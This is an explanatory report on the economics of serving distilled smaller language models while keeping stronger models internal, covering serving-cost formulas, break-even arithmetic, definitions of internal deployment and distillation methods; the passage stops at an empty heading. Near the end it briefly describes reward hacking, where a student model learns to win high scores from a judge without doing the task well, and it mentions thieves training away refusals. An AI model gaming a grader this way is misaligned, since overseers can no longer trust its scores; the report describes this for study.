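# Serving Smaller AI Models While Keeping the Strongest Weights Inside the Company

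## What it means to sell a smaller model and keep the strongest one inside

A company can train a very large language model, use it to train a smaller and cheaper one, sell access to the smaller one, and keep the large one for its own engineers and researchers. Using a large model to train a smaller one is called distillation. The large model, or teacher, supplies answers or probabilities, and the small model, or student, learns to reproduce them. Three researchers at Google introduced the technique in 2015, and according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, big technology companies now routinely apply it to their own models.

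A developer that serves a smaller model and keeps its strongest one inside saves money on every answer it sells. It also seems to gain security, because its most valuable asset sits on few machines. Since late 2026 there has been another reason to care about what companies keep inside. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, drew on more than two dozen sources who saw the gap between AI's power and human control over it widening dangerously fast.

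### Weights, tokens and replicas

A language model is a very long calculation that uses billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training. The weights hold most of what the developer paid for. Anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Minions* (2025), a paper on dividing work between small local models and large remote ones, describes how the chips run the model once to take in the customer's text, and then once for each further token of the answer.

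Each of those passes needs the weights, so the chips read them from memory each time. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each requires reading 140 gigabytes per token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, cites a top speed of about 150 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, an open model of that size. At two bytes per weight, that would mean reading about 21 terabytes a second, far more than any disk or ordinary network link can deliver. The weights therefore have to stay in the fast memory of the machines that produce the answers for as long as the model is on sale.

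Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Such a model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters used to produce any one token. The model card for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, under 4% of the total, with 16 of 896 experts chosen per token. The next token may use a different 16, so the idle experts must all stay in GPU memory too, according to the engineering note *expert parallelism*. At four bits per weight, the format Kimi K3 uses, the full set takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes.

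No single chip holds that much, so the developer spreads each running copy of the model, called a replica, over a group of chips. Kimi (2026) recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Swiss AI's *How to Size a Model for a GPU / Node*, a guide for people who run models on shared computers, separates two decisions: how many machines each replica needs for the model to fit, and how many replicas to start so that more people can use the model at once.

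One replica can serve many customers at once, because the chips can fetch each weight once and apply it to every request in the batch. But for most models and hardware, according to *Minions*, the arithmetic starts to take longer than the fetching at some batch size above 100 requests. Erdil shows that past this point a bigger batch makes every customer wait longer without making tokens any cheaper, so the developer does better to send the extra requests to another replica. More sales therefore lead to more copies of the weights. Ten full replicas of a model like Kimi K3 would occupy at least 640 chips and hold ten complete sets of its weights.

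Customers send prompts through an app or a programming interface and get text back. The weights stay in the data centre, but a patient outsider can still train another model on the answers, as Quanta Magazine notes.

### Why cost and secrecy seem to point the same way

The smaller model seems like the right one to sell for two reasons. If customers ask for most of the tokens, the company has to run the most copies of whichever model it sells. A smaller model needs fewer chips per copy and less arithmetic per token, so those copies cost less. A student model is also usually weaker than its teacher, so a thief who steals a copy gets a less capable model. The claim to test is that the model that is cheapest to serve is also the one that would do the least harm if stolen. If it holds, the company doesn't have to trade serving costs against security.

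It might not hold. The two sizes of a mixture-of-experts model already loosen it a little. The arithmetic per token follows the active parameters, while a thief walks off with the total. A developer could sell a model that does little work per token and still load trillions of weights into every replica it runs. (The memory is not free, of course, but a busy replica spreads that expense over many customers.)

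A second weakness is the assumption that an internal model runs on few machines. This holds if a few dozen researchers use it occasionally, but much less so if it writes the company's code all day through large numbers of software agents. Those agents send requests just as customers do, and past a certain batch size the developer has to start more replicas to serve them. The number of machines that hold the strongest weights therefore depends on how heavily the company uses the model as well as on whether it sells it.

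### Where the strongest weights end up

It is easy to run together four practices that leave the strongest weights in quite different places.

A withheld teacher is a model that a company uses to train the models it sells but never releases. Its weights stay on machines that only the company's own staff and systems can use. Model 2, which Anthropic described in August 2026, comes close to this. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, the company's best released model, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. People at the company used both models heavily for coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision) and generating data. If Model 2's data is used to train models that Anthropic sells, then Model 2 is a withheld teacher.

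Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5, but the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. So a developer can have a stronger model internally than the one it releases without having set out to build a teacher, and the gap between the two may be modest.

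In early internal use, staff work with a new model for weeks or months before the company releases it. Until then, an outsider cannot tell this from a withheld teacher, because in both cases the company is selling something weaker than what its staff use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it. In the late stages of developing Kimi K3, an early version did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chips. Kimi then put the model on sale and promised the weights to anyone who wanted to download them. Before release, the strongest weights are on the developer's own machines. Afterwards they are in every serving replica or, in Kimi's case, anywhere people choose to download them. Six months of secrecy protects the developer's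 lead for that long, which may be all the developer wants, but it does not protect the weights after release.

Restricted access means that the company sells only to vetted customers. Sometimes the model itself is restricted. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and called this a temporary step towards wider availability in the following weeks (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The weights of such a model are on serving machines from the first day, though serving a few customers takes fewer replicas than serving the general public.

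At other times, only a version with fewer safeguards is restricted. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, it described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate classifiers screened for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both versions were priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so price played no visible part in who got which. The classifiers limited what customers could get from the model, which is separate from where its weights were kept. The same underlying model was on general sale as Fable 5, so the restriction on Mythos 5 did not mean that its weights were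 confined to a few guarded machines.

The last arrangement is a served family, in which the company sells large and small models side by side. OpenAI's mini and nano models, for example, are smaller, faster variants of its flagship. The small models save money and take over traffic that would otherwise need more replicas of the large one. But because the flagship is for sale too, the strongest weights are still on the serving machines. A company can get most of the savings from a smaller model this way with hardly any of the secrecy, so the existence of a cheap model is weak evidence that a stronger one is being held back.

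Models also move between arrangements, sometimes quickly, so any classification of a developer's practice needs a date. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. In April 2026 the company offered it to a limited group of outside partners. By June, Fable 5, a model of the same class, had become available to the general public.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

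Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment, but several use the same test. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses this test too, as does *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which refers to use only "within the provider's walls". Under this test, a system no longer counts as internally deployed once outsiders can use it.

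Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately depart from this. They define an internally deployed model as one that carries out privileged tasks inside the company, whether or not the company also sells it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's research, development or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core systems for building and running models.

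In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were using both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for the same kinds of work. Outsiders could use Mythos 5 but not Model 2, so only Model 2 was internally deployed under the exclusive definition, while both were under the privileged-task definition. A few months earlier, a report by Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as its most capable model, used heavily within the company for coding and data generation and also available to certain customers. The exclusive definition leaves out even this model, so a regulator who asked for a list of internal deployments in those terms could have received one that omitted the model used for the most consequential work.

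Charnock and colleagues have the stronger argument when the concern is what a model might do inside the company, because a model that slips a flaw into training code does the same damage whether or not customers can also rent it. But they concede that exclusive use brings its own problems, and they propose the term "unreleased models" for models used this way. Outsiders have had no chance to probe such a model, so they can't say with much confidence what it can do or what a thief could do with it. That is the worry behind keeping the strongest weights inside, so exclusivity is the right criterion there. It makes sense to keep two terms. "Internal deployment" means putting a model to work inside the company that built it, whether or not it is also on sale. "Internal model" means a model that the company's own staff and systems use and the public cannot.

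Even the exclusive definition is ambiguous, because Stix and colleagues apply it to systems rather than weights, and a system includes the prompts and databases around the model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house for research, which comply with any request, including harmful ones that the public version would refuse. If Anthropic's engineers run Mythos 5 with internal tools and instructions that no customer has, one could fairly call the result a system available only to its developer, even though customers use the same weights, and Mythos 5 would then go back on the list.

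## Working out whether a smaller model is worth making

To decide whether a smaller model is worth making, a developer has to compare the one-time cost of making it with the saving on each token it serves. The saving is harder to estimate, because the cost per token of the same model on the same chips can vary several-fold depending on how many customers share it and how much text they send.

### What a token costs to serve

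Chips are the main expense, so the cost of a token is roughly the chip time it uses multiplied by the price of that time. For each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. They also have to read the weights and the KV cache from memory. The whole batch shares the weights, but each request has its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far and grows with every token.

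Arithmetic and memory reads can happen at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Erdil builds a basic formula on this, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, adds the cache. Combined and simplified, they give:

cost per output token = P × max( 2A ÷ C , (S ÷ b + K × L) ÷ W )

P is the price of one second on the chips that hold the replica. A is the number of active parameters, and C is the number of operations the chips can do per second. S is the size of all the weights in bytes, b the number of requests in the batch, K the bytes of cache per token of context, L the length of the context in tokens, and W the bytes the chips can read per second. So the arithmetic grows with active parameters, and the memory traffic grows with total parameters. (In a small batch the chips can skip experts that no request needs,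 but by Epoch AI's account this stops mattering above about 100 requests.)

Input tokens cost less to serve than output tokens because the model processes all of a request's input in parallel. One read of the weights covers thousands of tokens, so the cost comes mostly from the arithmetic.

Epoch AI works through an example using Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read the weights once. If each customer sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the rack spends about 869 milliseconds reading weights, however many customers there are, plus half a millisecond per customer reading caches. The arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per customer. With few customers, memory reads limit the speed,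 and almost all the time is spent reading weights. At about 870 customers, the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads, which makes that the largest batch worth running.

On those figures, the same rack running the same model produces about 109,000 output tokens a second with 100 customers and about 667,000 with 870. If a chip costs $3 an hour, a million output tokens cost 55 cents with 100 customers and 9 cents with 870.

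Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed.

Long requests cost much more to serve. At 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches its useful limit at 130 customers instead of 870. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like K2.6 if requests had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if they had 128,000. Making the input 16 times longer therefore cuts output 40-fold. A developer whose customers mostly run coding agents, which send long requests, can't estimate its costs from those of a developer whose customers ask short questions.

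Memory size matters as well as speed, because the weights and caches share the same memory. A model with 10 trillion total parameters at one byte each fills about half the memory of a 21-terabyte rack. If each request needs 115 gigabytes of cache, the other half holds about 90 requests, and the developer can't make the batch any bigger however many customers are waiting. A smaller model helps in two ways, because it has fewer weights to read and leaves room for more requests to share each read.

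Serving a model faster also costs more. In one of Erdil's simplified versions, serving a large model as fast as the hardware allows costs about three times the minimum per token. A small model can help with this without replacing the large one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. A developer can therefore get some of the savings from small models while still selling its largest.

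### When the student has paid for itself

The break-even rule is a single division:

break-even tokens = cost of making the student ÷ (teacher's cost per token − student's cost per token)

Suppose the teacher costs $5 per million tokens to run, the student costs $0.50, and making the student costs $30 million. The developer saves $4.50 on every million tokens, so it recovers the $30 million after about 6.7 trillion tokens. At a trillion tokens a day, that takes about a week.

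Most start-ups can't reach a trillion tokens a day, but the largest technology companies routinely do. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or two trillion a day. Google recently claimed to process 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms, or more than 100 trillion a day. At only 10 billion tokens a day, the student model in the example needs nearly two years to pay for itself.

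The student model may sell for less than two years. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. The S-1 is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. If a student sells for about six months, the one in the example needs roughly 37 billion tokens a day to break even.

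The $30 million also has to cover the teacher's chip time for producing training data, failed attempts and testing, as well as the final training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of total research computing at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If making a student follows the same pattern, a developer that budgets only for the final run will underestimate the cost by a factor of two or more. The cost of training the teacher doesn't count if the company wanted the teacher anyway.

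Whether a smaller model is worth making also depends on the quality of its answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper about training models to give shorter answers, measures cost per correct answer, which is the cost per token times the number of tokens per answer, divided by the share of answers that are right. By this measure, a student model that costs a tenth as much per token as its teacher, gives answers twice as long and is 80% as accurate would cost a quarter as much per correct answer.

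 The saving is then 75% rather than 90%, and the break-even point moves out to eight trillion tokens.

For a developer with little traffic, running two half-empty replicas can cost more than running one full one. If half its customers move to the student, both models run in smaller batches, so the cost of reading each model's weights is spread over fewer tokens.

### Why served models shrank after GPT-4

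Developers were acting on this arithmetic by 2024. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) reports that the largest models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Had the trend continued, models of nearly 10 trillion parameters would have appeared by the end of 2024. But Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

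OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the sizes of GPT-4o and Sonnet, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated how fast Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4, and at what cost. A version about an eighth of the size matched GPT-4o's speed and price, though Erdil warned that the result could easily be off by a factor of two. Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, which suggested that it was larger. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, gave the estimates some independent support, since both open models beat the original GPT-4 on benchmarks.

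Erdil gave four reasons for the change. Demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it became worth spending more on training to save on serving, either through distillation or by training small models on unusually large amounts of text. Researchers had also revised the scaling laws, the rules for dividing a training budget between model size and data, in favour of smaller models and more data. Reasoning models write many tokens that customers never see, which made cheap, fast tokens more valuable. Finally, developers had started to train on text that other models generate, so they could put more computing into each training token instead of into a larger model.

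The new scaling laws would have made models smaller even without paying users, so a small served model doesn't prove that a large teacher exists. Erdil expected the shrinking to end. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that in April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the race for parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks, which had reached a dead end.

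The method's weak point is that prices include profit. In May 2026, Epoch AI used a similar comparison for GPT-5.5, which was priced at about $30 per million output tokens, 7.5 times the price of Kimi K2.6 at about $4. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI's gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of serving, was 50%, and that Kimi charged close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost $15 per million output tokens to serve and would be much larger than Kimi K2.6. But if OpenAI's margin were 85%, GPT-5.5 would cost $4.50 to serve, barely more than Kimi's price, and most of the apparent difference in size would disappear.

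### Whether large models still cost too much to sell

Developers have to keep large models inside the company if serving them costs more than customers will pay. A first-principles estimate posted online in 2026 tests whether this applies to two Anthropic models. Its author guessed the models' sizes, worked out the chip time per token and compared the cost with Anthropic's prices.

| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
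|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (guess) | 650 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Total parameters (guess) | 3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Estimated cost per million input / output tokens | $0.57 / $9.00 | $0.79 / $12.50 |
| Price per million input / output tokens | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 |
| Estimated gross margin | 83–84% | 88–89% |

For Mythos 5, a million input tokens take 2.6 quintillion operations. A GB300 chip running at 60% of its rated speed does them in about a quarter of an hour, which costs $0.79 at $3.30 an hour. Output tokens cost 16 times as much because of the memory reads, assuming the average request is 500,000 tokens long. The overall margin also depends on what customers send. The author assumed that 98% of tokens are input and that 80 to 95% of those are repeats that the company still has cached. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for these repeated tokens, and the author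 counted their cost as zero.

Almost every input is a guess. The author inferred the size of Mythos 5 from the computing power that Anthropic probably had for training, and assumed that Opus 4.8 was built on the same base as Opus 4.0. One reader objected that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which suggests a newer base. If Opus has 400 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, its margin rises to 87–89%. The cache size is just as uncertain, because its ratio to model size differs about twentyfold between the open models that the author used as limits.

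The author assumed that memory runs at 70% of its rated speed, which looks optimistic because Epoch AI's fit to real runs gave 30%. Using 30% raises the cost of output tokens for Mythos 5 to about $29 per million and lowers the overall margin to between 74 and 80%. If every token cost three times the original estimate, Anthropic would still keep about two-thirds of the price. The conclusion that Anthropic can sell such a model at a profit therefore holds even if the cost estimates are far off, but the precise margins are not reliable.

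Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, of which less than a third is estimated to have gone on serving customers. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Counting only computing costs, the serving margin was therefore at least 82%. According to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* (许), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis read the prospectus as showing a margin of 85%. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) uses the same figure.

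These figures are averages over everything Anthropic sells, so profits from a cheap model could in principle be offsetting losses on an expensive one. They also show a rapid change from 2025, for which Epoch AI worked from a reported gross margin of 40%, with about $2.7 billion of serving costs on $4.5 billion of revenue. Arguments that large models are unaffordable are out of date if they rest on 2025 figures.

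Estimates of the cost of serving very large models have also fallen, partly because of expected improvements in hardware. In 2024 Erdil estimated that the chips of the day could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters for about $3,000 per million output tokens, not far from the cost of hiring a person. The 2026 estimate is $46 per million for a model with 240 trillion total parameters, running on the chips its author expects in 2028. Much of the difference comes from sparsity, since only 7.9 trillion of those parameters would be active. The forecast also depends on racks that don't exist yet.

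Low serving costs also make the student less urgent. With the assumed mix of tokens, an average million tokens from Mythos 5 costs only about $0.29 to $0.41 to serve, because most of them are repeated input. A student at a tenth of that cost saves $0.26 to $0.36 per million, so the developer needs to serve roughly 80 to 115 trillion tokens to recover $30 million. At a trillion tokens a day, that takes about three or four months rather than a week. The student is still worth making for a big service, but recovering the money takes up much of its commercial life.

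### When customers and researchers want the same chips

Gross margin depends on what customers pay and what the chips cost, but a company that can't get enough chips has to compare what a chip earns from customers with what it would contribute to research. In the break-even example, at a trillion tokens a day, the student frees chip time worth $4.5 million a day. At $3 a chip-hour, that is 62,500 chips running around the clock. In a shortage, those chips may be worth more to the company than the $4.5 million.

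There is good evidence that computing capacity is short. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while its rough proxies for demand grow about tenfold. It also notes that Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers also compete with it and could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

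Buying extra computing at short notice can be expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in its third quarter on short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, puts the quarter's total bill for computing and infrastructure at $9.86 billion, so short-term computing made up about half. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, partly because of $2 billion in charges for a donation programme. If extra chips cost twice the usual rate, moving a token to a student model saves twice as much, and the savings cover the $30 million in half the time.

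When chips are scarce, serving the smaller model can earn more even if the larger one is profitable. Suppose the larger model costs $5 per million tokens and sells for $25, while the smaller one costs $0.50 and sells for $10. Each dollar of chip time brings in $5 from the larger model and $20 from the smaller one. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore earns more by serving the smaller model first, for as long as customers want it. It can then use the remaining chips to serve the larger model to customers who won't accept the smaller one, or give them to research.

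At an 85% margin, a dollar of chip time brings in about $6.70 from customers, so research has to be worth more than that to justify displacing an average sale. Higher margins raise this threshold. But the next sale may earn less than the average one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. If the company has to cut prices to fill more chips, research doesn't need to be worth as much to justify using those chips instead.

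Some developers evidently value research highly, as Anthropic already uses most of its computing for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the core business plan to be "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without this. A company that believes this will think that a chip running the strongest model for its own researchers helps to produce every later model it sells. However, no outsider can check whether research is worth that much, and the same belief would justify almost any amount of internal use.

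Epoch AI instead expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models. Everyday users would move to smaller models, and the largest would go to the most productive uses, such as coding, where customers will pay for the latest capabilities. On this view, the company's own engineers would be one group of heavy users among several.

A developer can also earn money from a model that runs on another company's chips. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives roughly a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet as a high estimate of the computing power this takes. Historically, OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue. The arrangement leaves OpenAI's chips free for research, but it puts copies of the weights in another company's data centres, when the aim is to keep them on few machines.

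Shortages of a particular kind of chip may end within months. Anthropic sold Opus 4.0 for $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Opus 4.5 for a third of those prices. According to a guess in the 2026 estimate, racks with enough memory to run a model of that size efficiently only became plentiful during 2025. If so, Anthropic faced a shortage that might have justified keeping a large model inside the company, but it sold the model at a higher price instead.

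## Making the smaller model from the larger one

The cost of making a student model and the quality of the result depend largely on what the developer takes from the teacher. The developer can use the teacher's probabilities for each next word, text generated by the teacher, the teacher's scores for the student's own text, or its judgments of whole answers. A developer that owns the teacher can use all four and often combines them, while an outsider with access to a served model usually gets only text.

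### Matching the teacher's probabilities

To produce a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the only target is the token that came next in the text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) instead trained the smaller model, the student, to match all the probabilities produced by the larger model, the teacher, because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, a good image model will almost never mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

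Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so they divided every logit z by a number T, called the temperature, before converting it:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ T) over all tokens j)

At T = 1 this is the usual conversion, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three next words are possible. The teacher's numbers below come from an example in *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015). The student in this illustration ranks the two wrong cities in the opposite order from the teacher.

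| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Sydney | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Ordinary training can't tell these two models apart, because both give Canberra 0.95. The usual measure of mismatch, KL divergence, can. It adds up p × ln(p ÷ q) over the words, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Here it comes to 0.042 at T = 1 and 0.038 at T = 3. But raising the temperature also shrinks the training signal by about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiplied by T² to compensate. That makes 0.34, so the confusion between Sydney and Melbourne now counts about eight times as much. The full loss is

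loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × T² × KL divergence from teacher to student

where α sets how far the student follows the teacher rather than the real text. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the teacher.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146, or 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every picture of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single number in that network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for pictures of other digits.

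Temperature seems to matter less for language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the best students came from training at T = 1, perhaps because real text usually already has several plausible next words.

The main extra computation is running the teacher on every token the student trains on. As a rough rule, training a model takes six operations per active parameter per token, and running it takes two. If the student has 30 billion active parameters and the teacher has 300 billion, running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. The developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for other students. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a trillion tokens of training text would fill 200 petabytes, so the developer would have to keep only the few most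 likely tokens at each position.

In the standard version, the teacher and student also need the same vocabulary. The typical failure occurs when the student is too small to copy everything. This form of KL divergence penalizes the student for missing any output the teacher treats as possible, so the student spreads its probability too widely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a teacher whose probability has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. The student's peak covers both and puts too much probability in the gap between them.

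### Training on text the teacher wrote

A simpler method is to have the teacher answer a large set of prompts and train the student on the answers as if people had written them. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so the two models can have different vocabularies.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made its distilled models this way in January 2025, fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, its reasoning model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). On contest mathematics, R1 produced about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem. If every sample were that long, the set would total about 7 billion tokens. Even at $12.50 per million tokens, the estimated cost of output from Mythos 5, generating them would cost less than $100,000. A developer will generate more answers than it keeps, but the teacher's output can still be a small part of the total cost.

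The returns diminish as the number of training prompts grows, though. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student with 8 billion parameters reached 60% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, after training on 400,000 prompts. The lab estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million prompts.

A student trained like this learns only from the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own. After an early mistake, it can be in a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which a student with a small error rate ε at each step accumulates a total error proportional to ε × n² over n steps, so an answer ten times as long could accumulate a hundred times as much error. The samples are also a poor substitute for the teacher itself. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*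 (2026) points out that even a large set of answers leaves out much of what the teacher might have written.

### Letting the teacher grade the student's own text

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student do the writing. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher reads the answer once and reports how likely it would have been to choose each token. The student's reward is

reward for a token = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

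If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is +0.47. Averaged over the student's own text, the reward is KL divergence with the two models swapped and the sign reversed. It penalizes the student more for writing text to which the teacher gives a low probability than for leaving out alternatives, so a small student can settle on one good way to answer.

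Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small Qwen model treated as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding tokens.

This kind of feedback takes little computing. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started with a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning, in which the student tries problems and gets a reward for each attempt, raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised the same student's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $54,000 for reinforcement learning and $5,400 for distillation. In its own experiment,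 the lab used on-policy distillation to raise a student's score from 60% to 70% with an estimated 9 to 30 times less computing than training on more teacher-written text would have needed. The range depends on whether the computing used to write that text is counted, and the comparison relies on the extrapolation to 2 million prompts.

The teacher has to stay available while the student trains, because this method needs the teacher's probabilities throughout. The lab's code gets them by sending the student's text to the teacher through a programming interface, so the developer has no reason to copy its strongest weights onto the machines that train the student.

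The method can fail even with a strong teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. The better teacher was the one whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's. In another experiment, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The teacher scored slightly higher than the student, yet the student fell back to roughly its level before the reinforcement learning, because it copied the teacher's way of working, which it had earlier improved on. They also found that the teacher's marks became less reliable further into a long answer.

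When the student trains on its own text, a low score on a token doesn't show which token would have been better. If the student would almost never write the better token, training does little to make it more likely. This is one reason to train the student first on text the teacher wrote and then on its own, the order described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

A teacher can be the same size as its student. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), many developers now use reinforcement learning to train several copies of the same base model, each in one field such as mathematics or coding, and then distil them into a single student of the same size. So a developer that mentions distillation in a technical report isn't necessarily hiding a larger model.

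### Using the teacher as a judge

In another method, the student writes several answers to the same prompt, the teacher scores each answer as a whole, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer needs only one number per answer, and the student doesn't have to copy the teacher's way of solving the problem, so it may find a better one.

One number is very little feedback on a long answer because it doesn't show which step went wrong, so the student has to write a great many complete answers. The tenfold gap in the Qwen team's GPU-hours gives some idea of the compute this takes, although reinforcement learning in mathematics can often use a simple answer check instead of a judge.

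The typical failure is reward hacking, in which the student learns to get high scores without doing the task well. DeepSeek found model judges robust when they compared a short answer with a known correct one, but less reliable for open-ended writing, which has no such answer. DeepSeek also concluded that reward hacking was inevitable when a model scored each step of the reasoning.

### How much ability carries over

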